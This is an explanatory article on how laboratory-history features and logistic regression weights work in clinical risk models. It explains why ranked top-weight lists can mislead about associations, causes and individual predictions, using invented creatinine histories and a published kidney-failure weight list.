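# Top-weight lists as explanations of clinical predictions from laboratory histories: what they can and cannot show

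## What a laboratory-based prediction model is and what its weight list is asked to explain

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a patient into the probability of a later event, such as kidney failure within five years. A laboratory-based model takes most of those facts from blood and urine tests, many of which doctors ordered for other reasons. It uses the patient's laboratory history, which consists of all test results, with their dates, from a period before the prediction called the observation window. Many models reduce this history to summary features, each a single number computed from the results of one test, such as the latest or highest value. The simplest models then multiply each feature by a weight and add up the products. To explain such a model, researchers often list the features with the largest weights, in order. How much this top-weight list explains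 depends on what the reader wants to know, which varies between readers.

### From a creatinine history to a probability

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys clear it from the blood, so its level rises as the kidneys fail. Here are five results over three years for two invented patients, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| | Feb 2023 | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | May 2025 | Dec 2025 |
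|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Patient B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The task is to estimate, using only these results, how likely each patient is to start dialysis or receive a kidney transplant in the next five years. The numbers are realistic. Sanchez, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory Trajectories Improve Kidney Failure Risk Estimation*, found a median creatinine of 0.95 mg/dL among 270,009 Israeli adults with chronic kidney disease, and 1.51 mg/dL among those who later needed dialysis or a transplant. Patient A's creatinine rose from roughly the lower value to the higher one over three years, while Patient B's was at the higher value throughout.

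A doctor who reads only the December 2025 result cannot tell the two apart, yet the difference may matter. Sanchez and colleagues grouped patients by their latest kidney function and found that, in every group, those who went on to dialysis or transplant had lost kidney function more steeply in the years before. Kudamala, Kuruvikkattil and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories*, make the same point about haemoglobin, distinguishing a value of 11.5 g/dL that has held steady for three years from one that has fallen from 13.5.

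Logistic regression is the standard way to get from features to a probability. It starts with a weighted sum:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x$ is a feature, each $w$ its weight (also called a coefficient), and $b$ is a constant, the intercept. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, about −2.2. The detour is necessary because a weighted sum can come out at any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. To go back from log-odds to probability, one computes

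$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

Suppose a model has an intercept of −4.0 and just two features. One is the latest creatinine, with a weight of 0.8. The other is a trend indicator, which is 1 if the values rose over the window and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that the latest creatinine enters as a standardised value, meaning that the modeller has subtracted the average of all patients (say 1.0) and divided by the standard deviation (say 0.4). Both patients then have a standardised latest value of (1.5 − 1.0)/0.4 = 1.25. For patient A the sum is

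−4.0 + 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 = −2.5,

which gives a probability of 7.6%. For patient B the trend term drops out, the sum is −3.0, and the probability is 4.7%.

A weight has a fixed effect on the log-odds but not on the probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 1.8% probability to 4.7% and a 50% probability to 73%.

Features need to be standardised before their weights are ranked by size, because the size of a weight otherwise depends on the feature's units. Without standardisation, the invented model would need a weight of 2.0 per mg/dL of creatinine. For a European laboratory that reports in micromoles per litre, where the same result is a number 88.4 times as large, the weight would be 0.023. Every prediction would be identical, but creatinine might fall from the top of the list to the bottom. Standardisation expresses each weight per standard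 deviation, which removes the effect of units, though the weight of a yes-or-no feature like the trend indicator is still hard to compare with the others.

### Fitting the weights and measuring accuracy

In a real model, a computer fits the weights by searching for the values that make the recorded outcomes of past patients most probable. With dozens of overlapping features, this can produce large weights that reflect only chance patterns in the sample. Regularisation counters this by penalising large weights.

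L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks all of them towards zero but rarely to exactly zero, and it splits the weight between two features that carry nearly the same information. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. It tends to keep one of two near-duplicate features and drop the other. *Multi-task Prediction of Disease Onsets from Longitudinal Lab Tests* (Razavian, Marcus and Sontag, 2016) describes a kidney-failure model that still performed well under a heavy L1 penalty with only four features: urea nitrogen, age, gender and an estimate of the kidneys' filtering rate. The choice of penalty therefore affects which tests appear in a weight list, and a test may be missing because the penalty kept a near-duplicate instead.

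The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kudamala and colleagues predicted loss of mobility in 297,861 people. Using boosted decision trees, they got an AUC of 0.680 from age and gender alone, 0.755 after adding three-year averages of twelve routine measurements, and 0.797 after adding features for change over time. Logistic regression, a less flexible model whose weights can be listed directly, was less accurate, with an AUC of 0.726 on the same time-based features.

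AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so doubling every predicted risk does not change it. When Kudamala and colleagues recalibrated their predicted probabilities, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and actual outcome, improved from 0.174 to 0.083, while the AUC stayed at about 0.80.

### One list for the model, another for each patient

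An attribution is a score for each feature's share in a model's behaviour. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes global attributions, which depend only on the model, from local ones, which also depend on the patient's data. A top-weight list is global, so a model has the same list for every patient.

In the invented model, the global list ranks latest creatinine (0.8) above rising trend (0.5). A third patient's creatinine has risen from 0.7 to the average of 1.0. The standardised latest value is therefore 0 and adds nothing to this patient's log-odds, while the rising trend adds 0.5. The patient's own list therefore ranks the trend above the latest value.

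Published models show the same divergence. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine-learning model for predicting treatment failure*, a study of severe trauma, ranks a coma score first and multiple organ dysfunction second in its global list. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 0.657 against an average of 0.215, the coma score again contributed most, but organ dysfunction ranked below two severity scores and a muscle enzyme. This patient did not have organ dysfunction, and its absence raised the predicted risk, although across the cohort its absence was associated with lower risk. This could not happen in a plain logistic regression, because the absence would push every patient's risk in the same direction. It can happen in more flexible models, and a global list does not show it.

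Trees and neural networks have no single weight per feature, so researchers compute attributions instead, most often Shapley values, which divide one prediction among its features. The resulting lists look much like top-weight lists, and readers use them in much the same way.

Global lists appear mainly in papers and model documentation, while local lists appear mainly on screens. The Sepsis ImmunoScore has had both. It is a hospital test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and was the first AI sepsis tool authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues rank its 22 inputs, with procalcitonin (a blood marker of infection), breathing rate and systolic blood pressure at the top. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*,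 Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians the tool's screen with and without each patient's own attributions. The FDA's authorisation order (2024) requires the screen to include the information a user needs to interpret the output, but does not prescribe a ranked list. It names overreliance and misinterpretation among the risks.

Early-warning systems that run in the background provide similar information. According to Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), a tip sheet for the hospital's doctors, the overview page in a patient's chart shows the deterioration score and its contributing factors.

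### Four questions a reader may bring

Haufe and colleagues sort the purposes of such explanations into checking and correcting models and their data, discovering new associations, and choosing what to intervene on. Under checking they include a doctor's decision whether to trust a single prediction. That decision concerns one patient where the rest of the checking concerns the model, so it helps to count it separately:

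1. What moves the model's output?
2. Which tests are associated with the disease?
3. What would happen if treatment changed the value?
4. Should this prediction be trusted for this patient?

A software engineer may care only about what changes the model's output. For the invented model, the weights fully answer that question. Raising the latest creatinine by 0.4 mg/dL, with the trend indicator unchanged, raises the log-odds by 0.8. This answer doesn't depend on any facts about kidneys, and the weights would describe the model's behavior just as correctly if it had been trained on shuffled data.

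An association between a laboratory value and an outcome is a fact about patients, and one can look for it without a model, for example by comparing the creatinine of people who did and did not develop kidney failure. Researchers nonetheless infer associations from weight lists. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, describes its global explanation as highlighting correlations between the input features and sepsis. Haufe and colleagues reject that inference because a model can put weight on a feature that has no association with the outcome.

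The treatment question is causal, and its answer can differ greatly from what the model's arithmetic suggests. For example, a patient who loses muscle produces less creatinine, so the model's output drops even though the kidneys are no better. A starker example is *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of deaths among sepsis patients with liver injury, which ranks vasopressors second in its lists for both 14-day and 28-day mortality. Doctors give these drugs when blood pressure has collapsed, but anyone who took the list as a guide to treatment might conclude that withholding them would save lives. The researchers state that their attributions are not causal effects, and they publish the coefficients and intercepts so that others can recompute the predictions, but some lists come with neither the caveat nor the coefficients.

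A doctor at the bedside has to decide whether to trust a single prediction, and a good AUC is not enough to settle that. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. It also found a low positive predictive value, meaning that few of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

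A local list might help here by exposing a prediction that rested on a bad input, but only if someone notices the error. Zhang (2025), in *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features*, explains one patient's sepsis prediction from vital signs and finds the result broadly in line with clinical intuition. The values that lowered the predicted risk include a systolic blood pressure of 15, next to a diastolic pressure of 75. Systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two, so this is either a misprint or a faulty reading.

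Researchers often use a single list to answer several of these questions at once. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* models deaths in intensive care, and its top-ranked entry is the ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin. The paper presents the ranking as an account of what drives the predicted risk. It also takes the match between the leading entries and established sepsis markers as support for the model's biological plausibility and clinical validity, and it uses the same method to explain the scores of two individual patients. It does not interpret the ranking causally, but other researchers do interpret attributions this way. Haufe and colleagues cite intensive-care work that uses them to look for medications worth changing. Each of these readings needs its own evidence, and for most of them that evidence has to come from outside the list, either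 from the data used to fit the weights or from what happens to patients when doctors act.

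## Turning a laboratory history into latest, minimum, maximum and trend

Before a model can assign a weight to "creatinine, maximum", someone must decide which results count, what scale to put them on, and what to enter for a patient who never had the test. These decisions rarely appear in a top-weight list, but its entries mean little without them. Razavian and colleagues made these decisions for a logistic regression that predicted 133 conditions from 18 common blood tests in 298,000 Americans with health insurance, and published the model's largest weights for several diseases.

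### The window and the gap

Their observation window was the 36 months before the moment of prediction, and the outcome was a new diagnosis between 3 and 15 months after it. They left the three-month gap so that the model could not use tests taken just before a diagnosis. A doctor who suspects kidney disease orders tests to confirm it, and without the gap a model could reach a high AUC by detecting those tests.

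Hospital models use the same layout on a shorter scale. *TRACER* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2020) predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from seven days of tests with a gap of two days. The gap matters even more here because the outcome is itself a change in creatinine, defined as a rise of more than 26.5 micromoles per litre (0.3 mg/dL) within 48 hours, or to more than 1.5 times the lowest value of the past seven days. Without a gap, a feature like "change from the lowest value" would be almost the same as the outcome. Even with the gap, the seven days in the definition reach back five days into the observation window, so the low value used as the baseline for the rise can also be one of the model's inputs.

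The window also needs an end date for patients who never have the event. Zheng and colleagues counted back from the last recorded feature of the hospital stay for these patients, and from the moment of kidney injury for the others. The windows may therefore end at different stages of the stay in the two groups, and some weights may reflect that difference.

### Putting the tests on one scale

Razavian and colleagues standardised the results of each test and then computed their minimum, maximum and latest value. The linear baseline in *Clin-JEPA* (2026), a study of models for hospital records, computes the summaries first and then standardises each one. The two procedures can produce different rankings.

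Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 mg/dL for all creatinine results and 0.3 mg/dL for patients' minimums. A weight of 0.50 on the minimum under the first procedure, which divides by 0.4, becomes 0.375 under the second, which divides by 0.3, though the predictions are identical. To interpret a weight reported "per standard deviation", a reader needs to know which standard deviation was used.

Zheng and colleagues instead rescaled every result to between 0 and 1 using (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values in the data. This is sensitive to outliers. If one faulty creatinine of 40 mg/dL gets into the data, the difference between a healthy 1.0 and a worrying 1.5 shrinks to about 0.01, and the weight has to be very large for that difference to affect the prediction much.

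Percentage changes have to come before standardisation, which turns an average result into 0, because a percentage change from 0 is undefined.

### The features, computed for one patient

Patient C, also invented, has six creatinine results: 1.10, 0.95, 1.05, 1.00, 1.30 and 1.20 mg/dL, taken 34, 26, 19, 11, 5 and 1 months before the prediction. In the formulas, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the results from oldest to newest, $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are their dates, and a bar marks an average.

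| Feature | Formula | Patient C |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | $x_n$ | 1.20 |
| Minimum (nadir) | $\min x_i$ | 0.95 |
| Maximum | $\max x_i$ | 1.30 |
| Mean | $\bar{x}$ | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2/(n-1)}$ | 0.13 |
| Mean of the last 12 months | mean of the results in that period | 1.17 |
| Change from the previous result | $x_n - x_{n-1}$; divided by $x_{n-1}$ | −0.10; −7.7% |
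| Change from the first result | $x_n - x_1$; divided by $x_1$ | +0.10; +9.1% |
| Change from the nadir | $x_n - \min x_i$; divided by $\min x_i$ | +0.25; +26.3% |
| Slope of the last two results | $(x_n - x_{n-1})/(t_n - t_{n-1})$ | −0.30 per year |
| Slope from first to last | $(x_n - x_1)/(t_n - t_1)$ | +0.04 per year |
| Least-squares slope | $\sum (t_i-\bar{t})(x_i-\bar{x})/\sum (t_i-\bar{t})^2$ | +0.07 per year |
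| Time since the last test | prediction date $- t_n$ | 1 month |
| Number of tests | $n$ | 6 |

Researchers still use these old, simple features. *Clin-JEPA* computes the mean, latest, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and last-minus-first change for each of 400 hourly series. Kudamala and colleagues use the mean, standard deviation, last-minus-first change, count and least-squares slope. AI agents now write such features too. Those generated by *DoctorAgents* (2026), a system that builds models from small clinical datasets, include the first-to-last slope of bicarbonate over 48 hours.

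A feature name such as "maximum" can mislead. In *Clin-JEPA*, each hourly value of a vital sign or laboratory test is the mean of that hour's readings, so the "maximum" is the highest hourly mean and may be lower than the highest reading. Whether the maximum is the best or worst value also depends on the test. *DoctorAgents* describes the highest anion gap (a measure of acid build-up) as the worst value and the highest coma score as the best.

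The sign of a change is not standard either. Valko and Hauskrecht (2026), in *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions*, compute 40 features for each numeric test. They define the last difference as the previous result minus the latest, so a rise is negative, but the nadir difference as the latest result minus the nadir, so a rise is positive. *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2026) uses similar features but defines the last difference as the latest result minus the previous one. Kudamala and colleagues fit their slope against "days before index". If those days are positive numbers, they decrease as time passes, so a rising test has a negative slope. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a weight of −0.4 on "creatinine change".

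Trend indicators are even vaguer, because Razavian and colleagues give each test an "increasing" and a "decreasing" indicator but no numerical rule for either. Patient C's results are increasing if the rule compares the last result with the first or uses the sign of the least-squares slope. They are decreasing if the rule compares the last two results, and neither if every result has to be higher than the one before. For their separate kidney-failure model, Razavian and colleagues added a third indicator, "fluctuated", and computed all three over the last 3 months, the last 6 months and the full year.

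### Patients with too few results

A single result gives a minimum but not a slope, because the denominator of the slope formula is zero. The standard deviation is also undefined. *FedEHR-Agents* (2026), another system in which AI agents build models from health records, includes an instruction not to construct change or variability features when there are too few results to estimate them. That is sound advice, but a model that uses slope for other patients still needs a value in the slope column for patients with too few results.

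A trend can't be calculated from a single value. If the modeller enters 0 for the missing trend, the patient looks stable, and if the modeller enters the median, the patient looks typical. With an indicator that records only whether the values rose, 0 can mean either that they did not rise or that there was only one value.

Kudamala and colleagues and *Clin-JEPA* fill gaps with medians from the training data. Both also include a count of measurements, which lets the model distinguish a patient with a typical result from one with no result. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) carries the most recent value forward and uses the population median only if there has been no measurement yet. The "value at hour 24" in its model can therefore be many hours old.

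### Lost information and built-in ties

Here is a second history with the same dates as Patient C's: 1.10, 1.30, 1.25, 1.20, 0.95, 1.20. The minimum, maximum and latest value are the same as Patient C's, and the last result is again higher than the first. If "increasing" means last above first, a model with only the five kinds of feature in Razavian and colleagues' lists must give both patients the same risk, even though the second patient's results peaked more than two years ago and Patient C's peaked five months ago. The least-squares slope does distinguish them, at −0.03 mg/dL per year for the second patient and +0.07 for Patient C.

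How much the lost information matters depends on what else the model has. Sanchez and colleagues compared models that used only latest values with models that added minimums, maximums, means, slopes and features for sudden changes in trajectory. They measured average precision, which summarises, over all possible cut-offs, what share of the flagged patients go on to have the event. For kidney failure within five years, the extra features raised average precision from 0.533 to 0.567 when kidney filtration was the only test, and from 0.617 to 0.629 when there were five tests. Variability and long-term baseline contributed more than slope. A smoothed estimate of recent kidney function also helped substantially, which suggests that a single latest value is a noisy measure of a patient's current kidney function.

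Many of the features are also tied to each other by construction. If they come from the same results, then

$$\text{minimum} \le \text{latest} \le \text{maximum}.$$

After a single test, the latest, minimum and maximum values are equal. In a steadily rising series, such as Patient A's, the latest value is also the maximum, and in a steadily falling one it is the minimum. The latest value is often an extreme even without a trend. If *n* different results come in random order, the last is the highest or lowest with probability 2/*n*. A patient tested once a year has three results in a 36-month window, so if the order is random, the latest value equals the minimum or maximum for two in three such patients.

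Differences create exact ties. Valko and Hauskrecht's set contains the latest value *A*, the nadir *D* and the difference *A* − *D*. For every patient,

$$0.8A = 0.3A + 0.5(A-D) + 0.5D.$$

A model with a single weight of 0.8 and a model with these three weights make identical predictions but have quite different top-weight lists. Both fit the data equally well, so which one results depends on the fitting procedure.

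The two trend indicators are also related, though less obviously. If they compare the last result with the first, they add up to 1 for everyone whose first and last results differ, and to 0 for everyone with a single result. Their sum therefore nearly identifies who had the test more than once, which reflects test ordering as much as the patient's blood. The maximum also depends on the number of tests. In a stable patient whose results follow a normal distribution, the highest result is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the patient's mean with 3 tests and 1.63 with 12.

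### One weight for a whole window

Averaging over a window also gives every day in it the same weight, since a weight *w* on the mean of seven daily values is the same as a weight of *w*/7 on each day. Zheng and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to seven-day averages and seven others, one to each day's data. They compared the weights of urea, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar. The daily weight of urea more than doubled over the week before the prediction, while that of HbA1c stayed low and nearly flat. Their doctors found this plausible, since urea tracks kidney function and HbA1c mainly reflects diabetes. The model fitted to averages has only one weight for urea, so it cannot show the rise.

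Before plotting the weights, the researchers applied a softmax to them, which raises *e* to the power of each weight and divides by the sum over all features. This gives every feature a positive share, even those with negative weights. With 709 features, equal weights would give each a share of 0.0014, and the HbA1c shares lie between 0.0009 and 0.0014. Urea's share rises to about 0.015, but a change in share can come partly from the weights of other features. Each daily model also has only that day's values, so the urea weight on the last day also reflects whatever earlier days would have contributed. A single model with seven urea features would be a cleaner test.

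Johnson and colleagues let the fitting procedure choose the window. They predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of intensive care for 11,035 patients, and gave every combination of measurement and summary its own duration *C*. Only the last *C* hours before the prediction time *T* should count. A hard cut-off is difficult to optimise, because a small change in *C* usually changes nothing, so they gave each hour *t* a smooth weight instead:

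$$w_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-T+C)/\tau}}$$

With *T* = 24, *C* = 6 and their τ of 0.1, hour 19 gets a weight of 0.99995, hour 18 gets 0.5 and hour 17 gets 0.00005. The mean is then a weighted average over the hours with a measurement. They learned thresholds in the same way, for features such as the proportion of time with a coma score below 6.08.

A logistic regression on all the hourly values had a test AUC of 0.867. Adding summaries over the whole day raised it to 0.882, and learning the time windows for the summaries raised it to 0.887. A neural network reached 0.900. Most of the logistic regression's gain therefore came from adding the whole-day summaries. Learning the windows added 0.005, but each AUC had a standard error of about 0.006, so this is weak evidence that learned windows help.

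It is also unclear how much one can infer about timing from the learned windows. Of the eleven windows among the model's key features, nine begin by hour 7 and so cover most of the day. Johnson and colleagues report that some durations depended on their starting values, and they recommend using clinical knowledge to choose the starting values. The steepness of the formula probably contributes, since the weights an hour away from the cut-off hardly change when *C* changes. The hours in an entry such as "oxygen saturation below 92%, hours 10 to 24" may therefore depend partly on where the search began.

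### When a trend is only noise

Two creatinine results from a person whose kidneys have not changed will still differ. The person's own level fluctuates, and the analyser adds some error. Laboratory medicine expresses both as percentages of the result: the within-person variation CVi and the analytical variation CVa. Together they give a single result a variance of CVa² + CVi². The difference between two independent results has twice that variance, which is where the √2 in the reference change value (RCV) comes from:

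$$\text{RCV} = \sqrt{2}\cdot z\cdot\sqrt{CV_a^2 + CV_i^2}$$

With *z* = 1.96, the change between two results from a stable patient exceeds the RCV, in either direction, 5% of the time. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* gives a *z* of 1.65 when only one direction matters.

For creatinine, Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, took CVa from 22 months of quality-control data in 29 Malaysian primary-care laboratories. The median CVa was 3.5% at low concentrations and 2.7% at higher ones, which gives RCVs of 15.6% and 14.3% if CVi is 4.4%. With the CVa of the least precise tenth of their data, the RCV rises to as much as 20.9%. The CVi is also uncertain. Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated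 glomerular filtration rate*, pooled 37 studies and got 5.2%, but the individual estimates ranged from 1.2% to 13.4%. A threshold of about 15% is reasonable for creatinine in a good laboratory, and 20% is safer if the laboratory is unknown.

Some laboratories use a logarithmic version of the formula because creatinine values are skewed. With this version, *GFR estimation is complicated by a high incidence of non-steady-state serum creatinine* reports limits of +18% for a rise and −15% for a fall. Laboratories that use the RCV to catch faulty or mixed-up samples want fewer false alarms, so *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* sets *z* at 2.58 and gets an RCV of 19%.

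By these standards, Patient C's 9% rise since the first result and 8% fall since the previous one could easily be noise. The 26% rise from the nadir looks real, but the RCV is meant for two results chosen in advance, and the nadir was chosen because it was the lowest. In a stable patient with six results and normally distributed noise, the latest exceeds the lowest of the other five by more than the RCV about 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one earlier result chosen in advance.

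A bare "increasing" indicator has no threshold. If it compares the last result with the first, it is 1 for half of all stable patients. Suppose that 10% of patients have truly rising creatinine, that the indicator is 1 for all of them, and that the other patients are stable. The indicator is then 1 for 55% of patients, and fewer than one in five of those is getting worse. If the indicator required a rise larger than the RCV, and every true rise exceeded the RCV, the proportion would be about four in five. The bare indicator can still improve a model's predictions, but its weight reflects a group made up mostly of stable patients.

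The same word also describes very different changes in different tests. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* lists reference change values of 3.4% for sodium, 20.8% for creatinine, 34.6% for urea nitrogen and 56% for the liver enzyme ALT. The indicator is set to 1 both for a 5% rise in sodium, which is probably real, and for a 30% rise in ALT, which may well be ordinary variation.

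One weakness of an RCV threshold is that it assumes everyone has the same within-person variation. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* also warns against using it on samples from different times of day, since published CVi values usually come from morning samples. The threshold can also miss slow change when applied only to neighbouring results. Patient A's creatinine rose by less than 15% at each step from 0.9 to 1.0 to 1.1, but by 67% over the whole window.

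A least-squares slope uses all the results, and its standard error is the noise in a single result divided by $\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar{t})^2}$. For Patient C, noise of 5.2% around a mean of 1.10 gives a standard error of 0.024 mg/dL per year, which puts the slope of 0.072 three standard errors from zero. However, the six results scatter around the fitted line about twice as widely as that noise would explain, mainly because of the jump from 1.00 to 1.30. With the observed scatter, the standard error is 0.05, and the slope could be zero. Patient C's creatinine has probably not risen steadily, and a feature for variability would capture that better than any of the trend features.

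## Fitting the model, ranking the weights and reading a published list

Once each patient's history has become a row of summary features, a computer can fit the weights and sort them by size within minutes, but interpreting the sorted list is harder. The lists that Razavian and colleagues published in 2016 are good for practice because their model is simple and the lists can be misread in most of the common ways.

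### The study behind the lists

The researchers began with 4.1 million Americans who had health insurance between 2005 and 2013, and kept the 298,000 who had at least one laboratory result a year for three or more consecutive years. This rule favours people under regular medical care, so the weights may not apply to people who rarely have blood taken. The 18 tests were a standard panel for kidneys, liver, blood sugar and salts, plus cholesterol tests and bilirubin. At the time, guidelines recommended these tests yearly and most American insurers paid for them.

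A patient counted as having the disease only if its diagnosis code appeared in at least two different months of the 12-month outcome period, because doctors sometimes enter a code for a disease they only suspect. The researchers excluded anyone who had even one code for the disease before the outcome period began.

They fitted a separate logistic regression for each of the 133 conditions, using 90 features made up of the latest value, minimum, maximum and two trend indicators of each test. They divided the patients at random into 100,000 for fitting the weights, 100,000 for choosing the settings and 98,000 for measuring accuracy. The settings, chosen separately for each condition, were the strength of regularisation and its type, which could be L1, L2 or dropout (a method that blanks random inputs during fitting). They do not report which type they used for each condition, which makes the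 lists harder to interpret because the type affects which features appear.

Razavian and colleagues presented the work at the first Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference, mainly to show that neural networks predicted better than these regressions. The weight lists are in the supplement.

In an earlier paper on the same people, *Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks for Diagnosis from Lab Tests*, Razavian and Sontag (2015) fitted logistic regressions to only the 18 maximums. The AUC was 0.836 for moderate chronic kidney disease (0.846 with all 90 features), 0.795 for acute kidney failure (0.805) and 0.744 for heart failure (0.739). The comparison is rough because the earlier paper used a 24-month outcome period, but the other 72 features do not seem to have added much. A feature can therefore have a large weight in these lists even though a model without it would rank patients about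 as well.

### The list for end-stage renal disease

End-stage renal disease is kidney failure that requires dialysis or a transplant. The model that predicts it had an AUC of 0.886, the highest of all the logistic regressions, on a test set with 837 positive examples. The supplement lists the model's 20 largest weights. Here are the first twelve, with the test names written out and an odds ratio added to each.

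| | Feature | Weight | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glucose, decreasing | −1.099 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Chloride, latest | 0.499 | 1.65 |
| 3 | Glucose, latest | −0.485 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Creatinine, maximum | 0.484 | 1.62 |
| 5 | Carbon dioxide, increasing | 0.450 | 1.57 |
| 6 | LDL cholesterol, minimum | 0.304 | 1.35 |
| 7 | LDL cholesterol, latest | −0.254 | 0.78 |
| 8 | Glucose, minimum | −0.251 | 0.78 |
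| 9 | Calcium, decreasing | −0.239 | 0.79 |
| 10 | Urea nitrogen, increasing | 0.234 | 1.26 |
| 11 | Alanine aminotransferase, increasing | 0.226 | 1.25 |
| 12 | LDL cholesterol, increasing | −0.216 | 0.81 |

The remaining eight weights run from −0.214 (urea nitrogen, maximum) down to 0.121 (protein, increasing).

Most people in an insured population have working kidneys, and kidney failure usually follows years of chronic kidney disease, so a model can get a high AUC here largely by identifying people whose kidneys are already diseased. The task was harder for Razavian and colleagues' separate models of 5,484 patients with advanced kidney disease, and the two logistic regressions reached AUCs of only 0.755 and 0.768. Those models also had different inputs, so the difference in patients does not explain the whole gap. Still, the list above is a poor guide to which kidney patients will get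 worse fastest.

The paper does not report the intercepts or the tests' means and standard deviations. Without these, readers cannot compute a patient's probability from the list or tell what a weight means in milligrams per decilitre.

### From weights to odds ratios

The odds are *e* raised to the power of the log-odds. If a feature with weight *w* goes up by 1 and nothing else changes, then

$$\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}} = \frac{e^{\,b + w(x+1) + \dots}}{e^{\,b + wx + \dots}} = e^{w}.$$

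The odds ratio for "glucose, decreasing" is $e^{-1.099} = 0.33$, so a patient with the indicator set to 1 has a third of the odds of an otherwise identical patient with a 0. For "creatinine, maximum" it is $e^{0.4837} = 1.62$ per standard deviation of creatinine.

Most people in this study had a low risk, so cutting their odds to a third also cuts their probability to about a third. But a predicted risk of 50% would drop only to 25%.

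Odds ratios are also awkward to rank by eye. The latest chloride and the latest glucose have weights of almost equal size but opposite sign. Their odds ratios are 1.65 and 0.62, and the first looks further from 1. To compare them, the reader has to invert the smaller ratio (1/0.62 = 1.61) or go back to the weights.

The meaning of a weight per standard deviation depends on how widely results vary in the data. If the standard deviation of creatinine was 0.4 mg/dL, the weight of 0.4837 amounts to an odds ratio of 3.35 per mg/dL. If it was 0.8, the odds ratio is 1.83. Both standard deviations are plausible because creatinine has a long upper tail. If the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.4, replacing 1 result in 500 with a dialysis patient's result of 8 raises the standard deviation to about 0.5. The same difference in creatinine between two patients is then fewer standard deviations.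 This makes weights per standard deviation hard to compare between studies, as *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) also notes.

### First place depends on the unit

The published order compares unlike steps. For a numeric feature such as "creatinine, maximum", one step is a standard deviation of the test. For a trend indicator, it is the whole distance from a patient without the trend to a patient with it. An indicator that is 1 for a share *q* of patients has a standard deviation of

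$$\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

and one can multiply its weight by this number to express it per standard deviation too.

Razavian and colleagues do not publish the share of patients with each indicator, and the model's top feature depends on the share with falling glucose. If we assume that share is 20%, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the weight becomes −1.099 × 0.4 = −0.44. "Glucose, decreasing" then drops from first place to fourth, behind the latest chloride, the latest glucose and the maximum creatinine. It still ranks above the other indicators, because the weight of "carbon dioxide, increasing" also shrinks, to 0.225 at most. If half the patients had falling glucose, which is what a bare comparison of first and last results gives in stable patients, the weight would be −0.55 and the entry would stay first. It stays first for any share between 29% and 71%.

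Gelman instead suggests leaving indicators alone and dividing numeric features by two standard deviations, which makes their weights twice as large as dividing by one would. He chose two because an indicator split evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from 0 to 1 is a step of two standard deviations. Each weight then gives the difference in the prediction between roughly a low value and a high one. This rescaling can change the order of the weights. In his regression of Americans' party identification, the indicator for black respondents has a raw weight of −0.98, twice the size of the 0.49 for parents' party. After rescaling, the weight for parents' party is 1.66, while the indicator's is still −0.98.

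The table below applies both methods to the top of the renal list. It treats each numeric feature's standard deviation as 1, which is only roughly right because the researchers standardised each test's results before computing minimums and maximums.

| Feature | As published | Per standard deviation, if every trend applies to 20% of patients | Gelman's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, decreasing | −1.10 (1st) | −0.44 (4th) | −1.10 (1st) |
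| Chloride, latest | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.50 (1st) | 1.00 (2nd) |
| Glucose, latest | −0.49 (3rd) | −0.49 (2nd) | −0.97 (3rd) |
| Creatinine, maximum | 0.48 (4th) | 0.48 (3rd) | 0.97 (4th) |
| Carbon dioxide, increasing | 0.45 (5th) | 0.18 (11th) | 0.45 (8th) |
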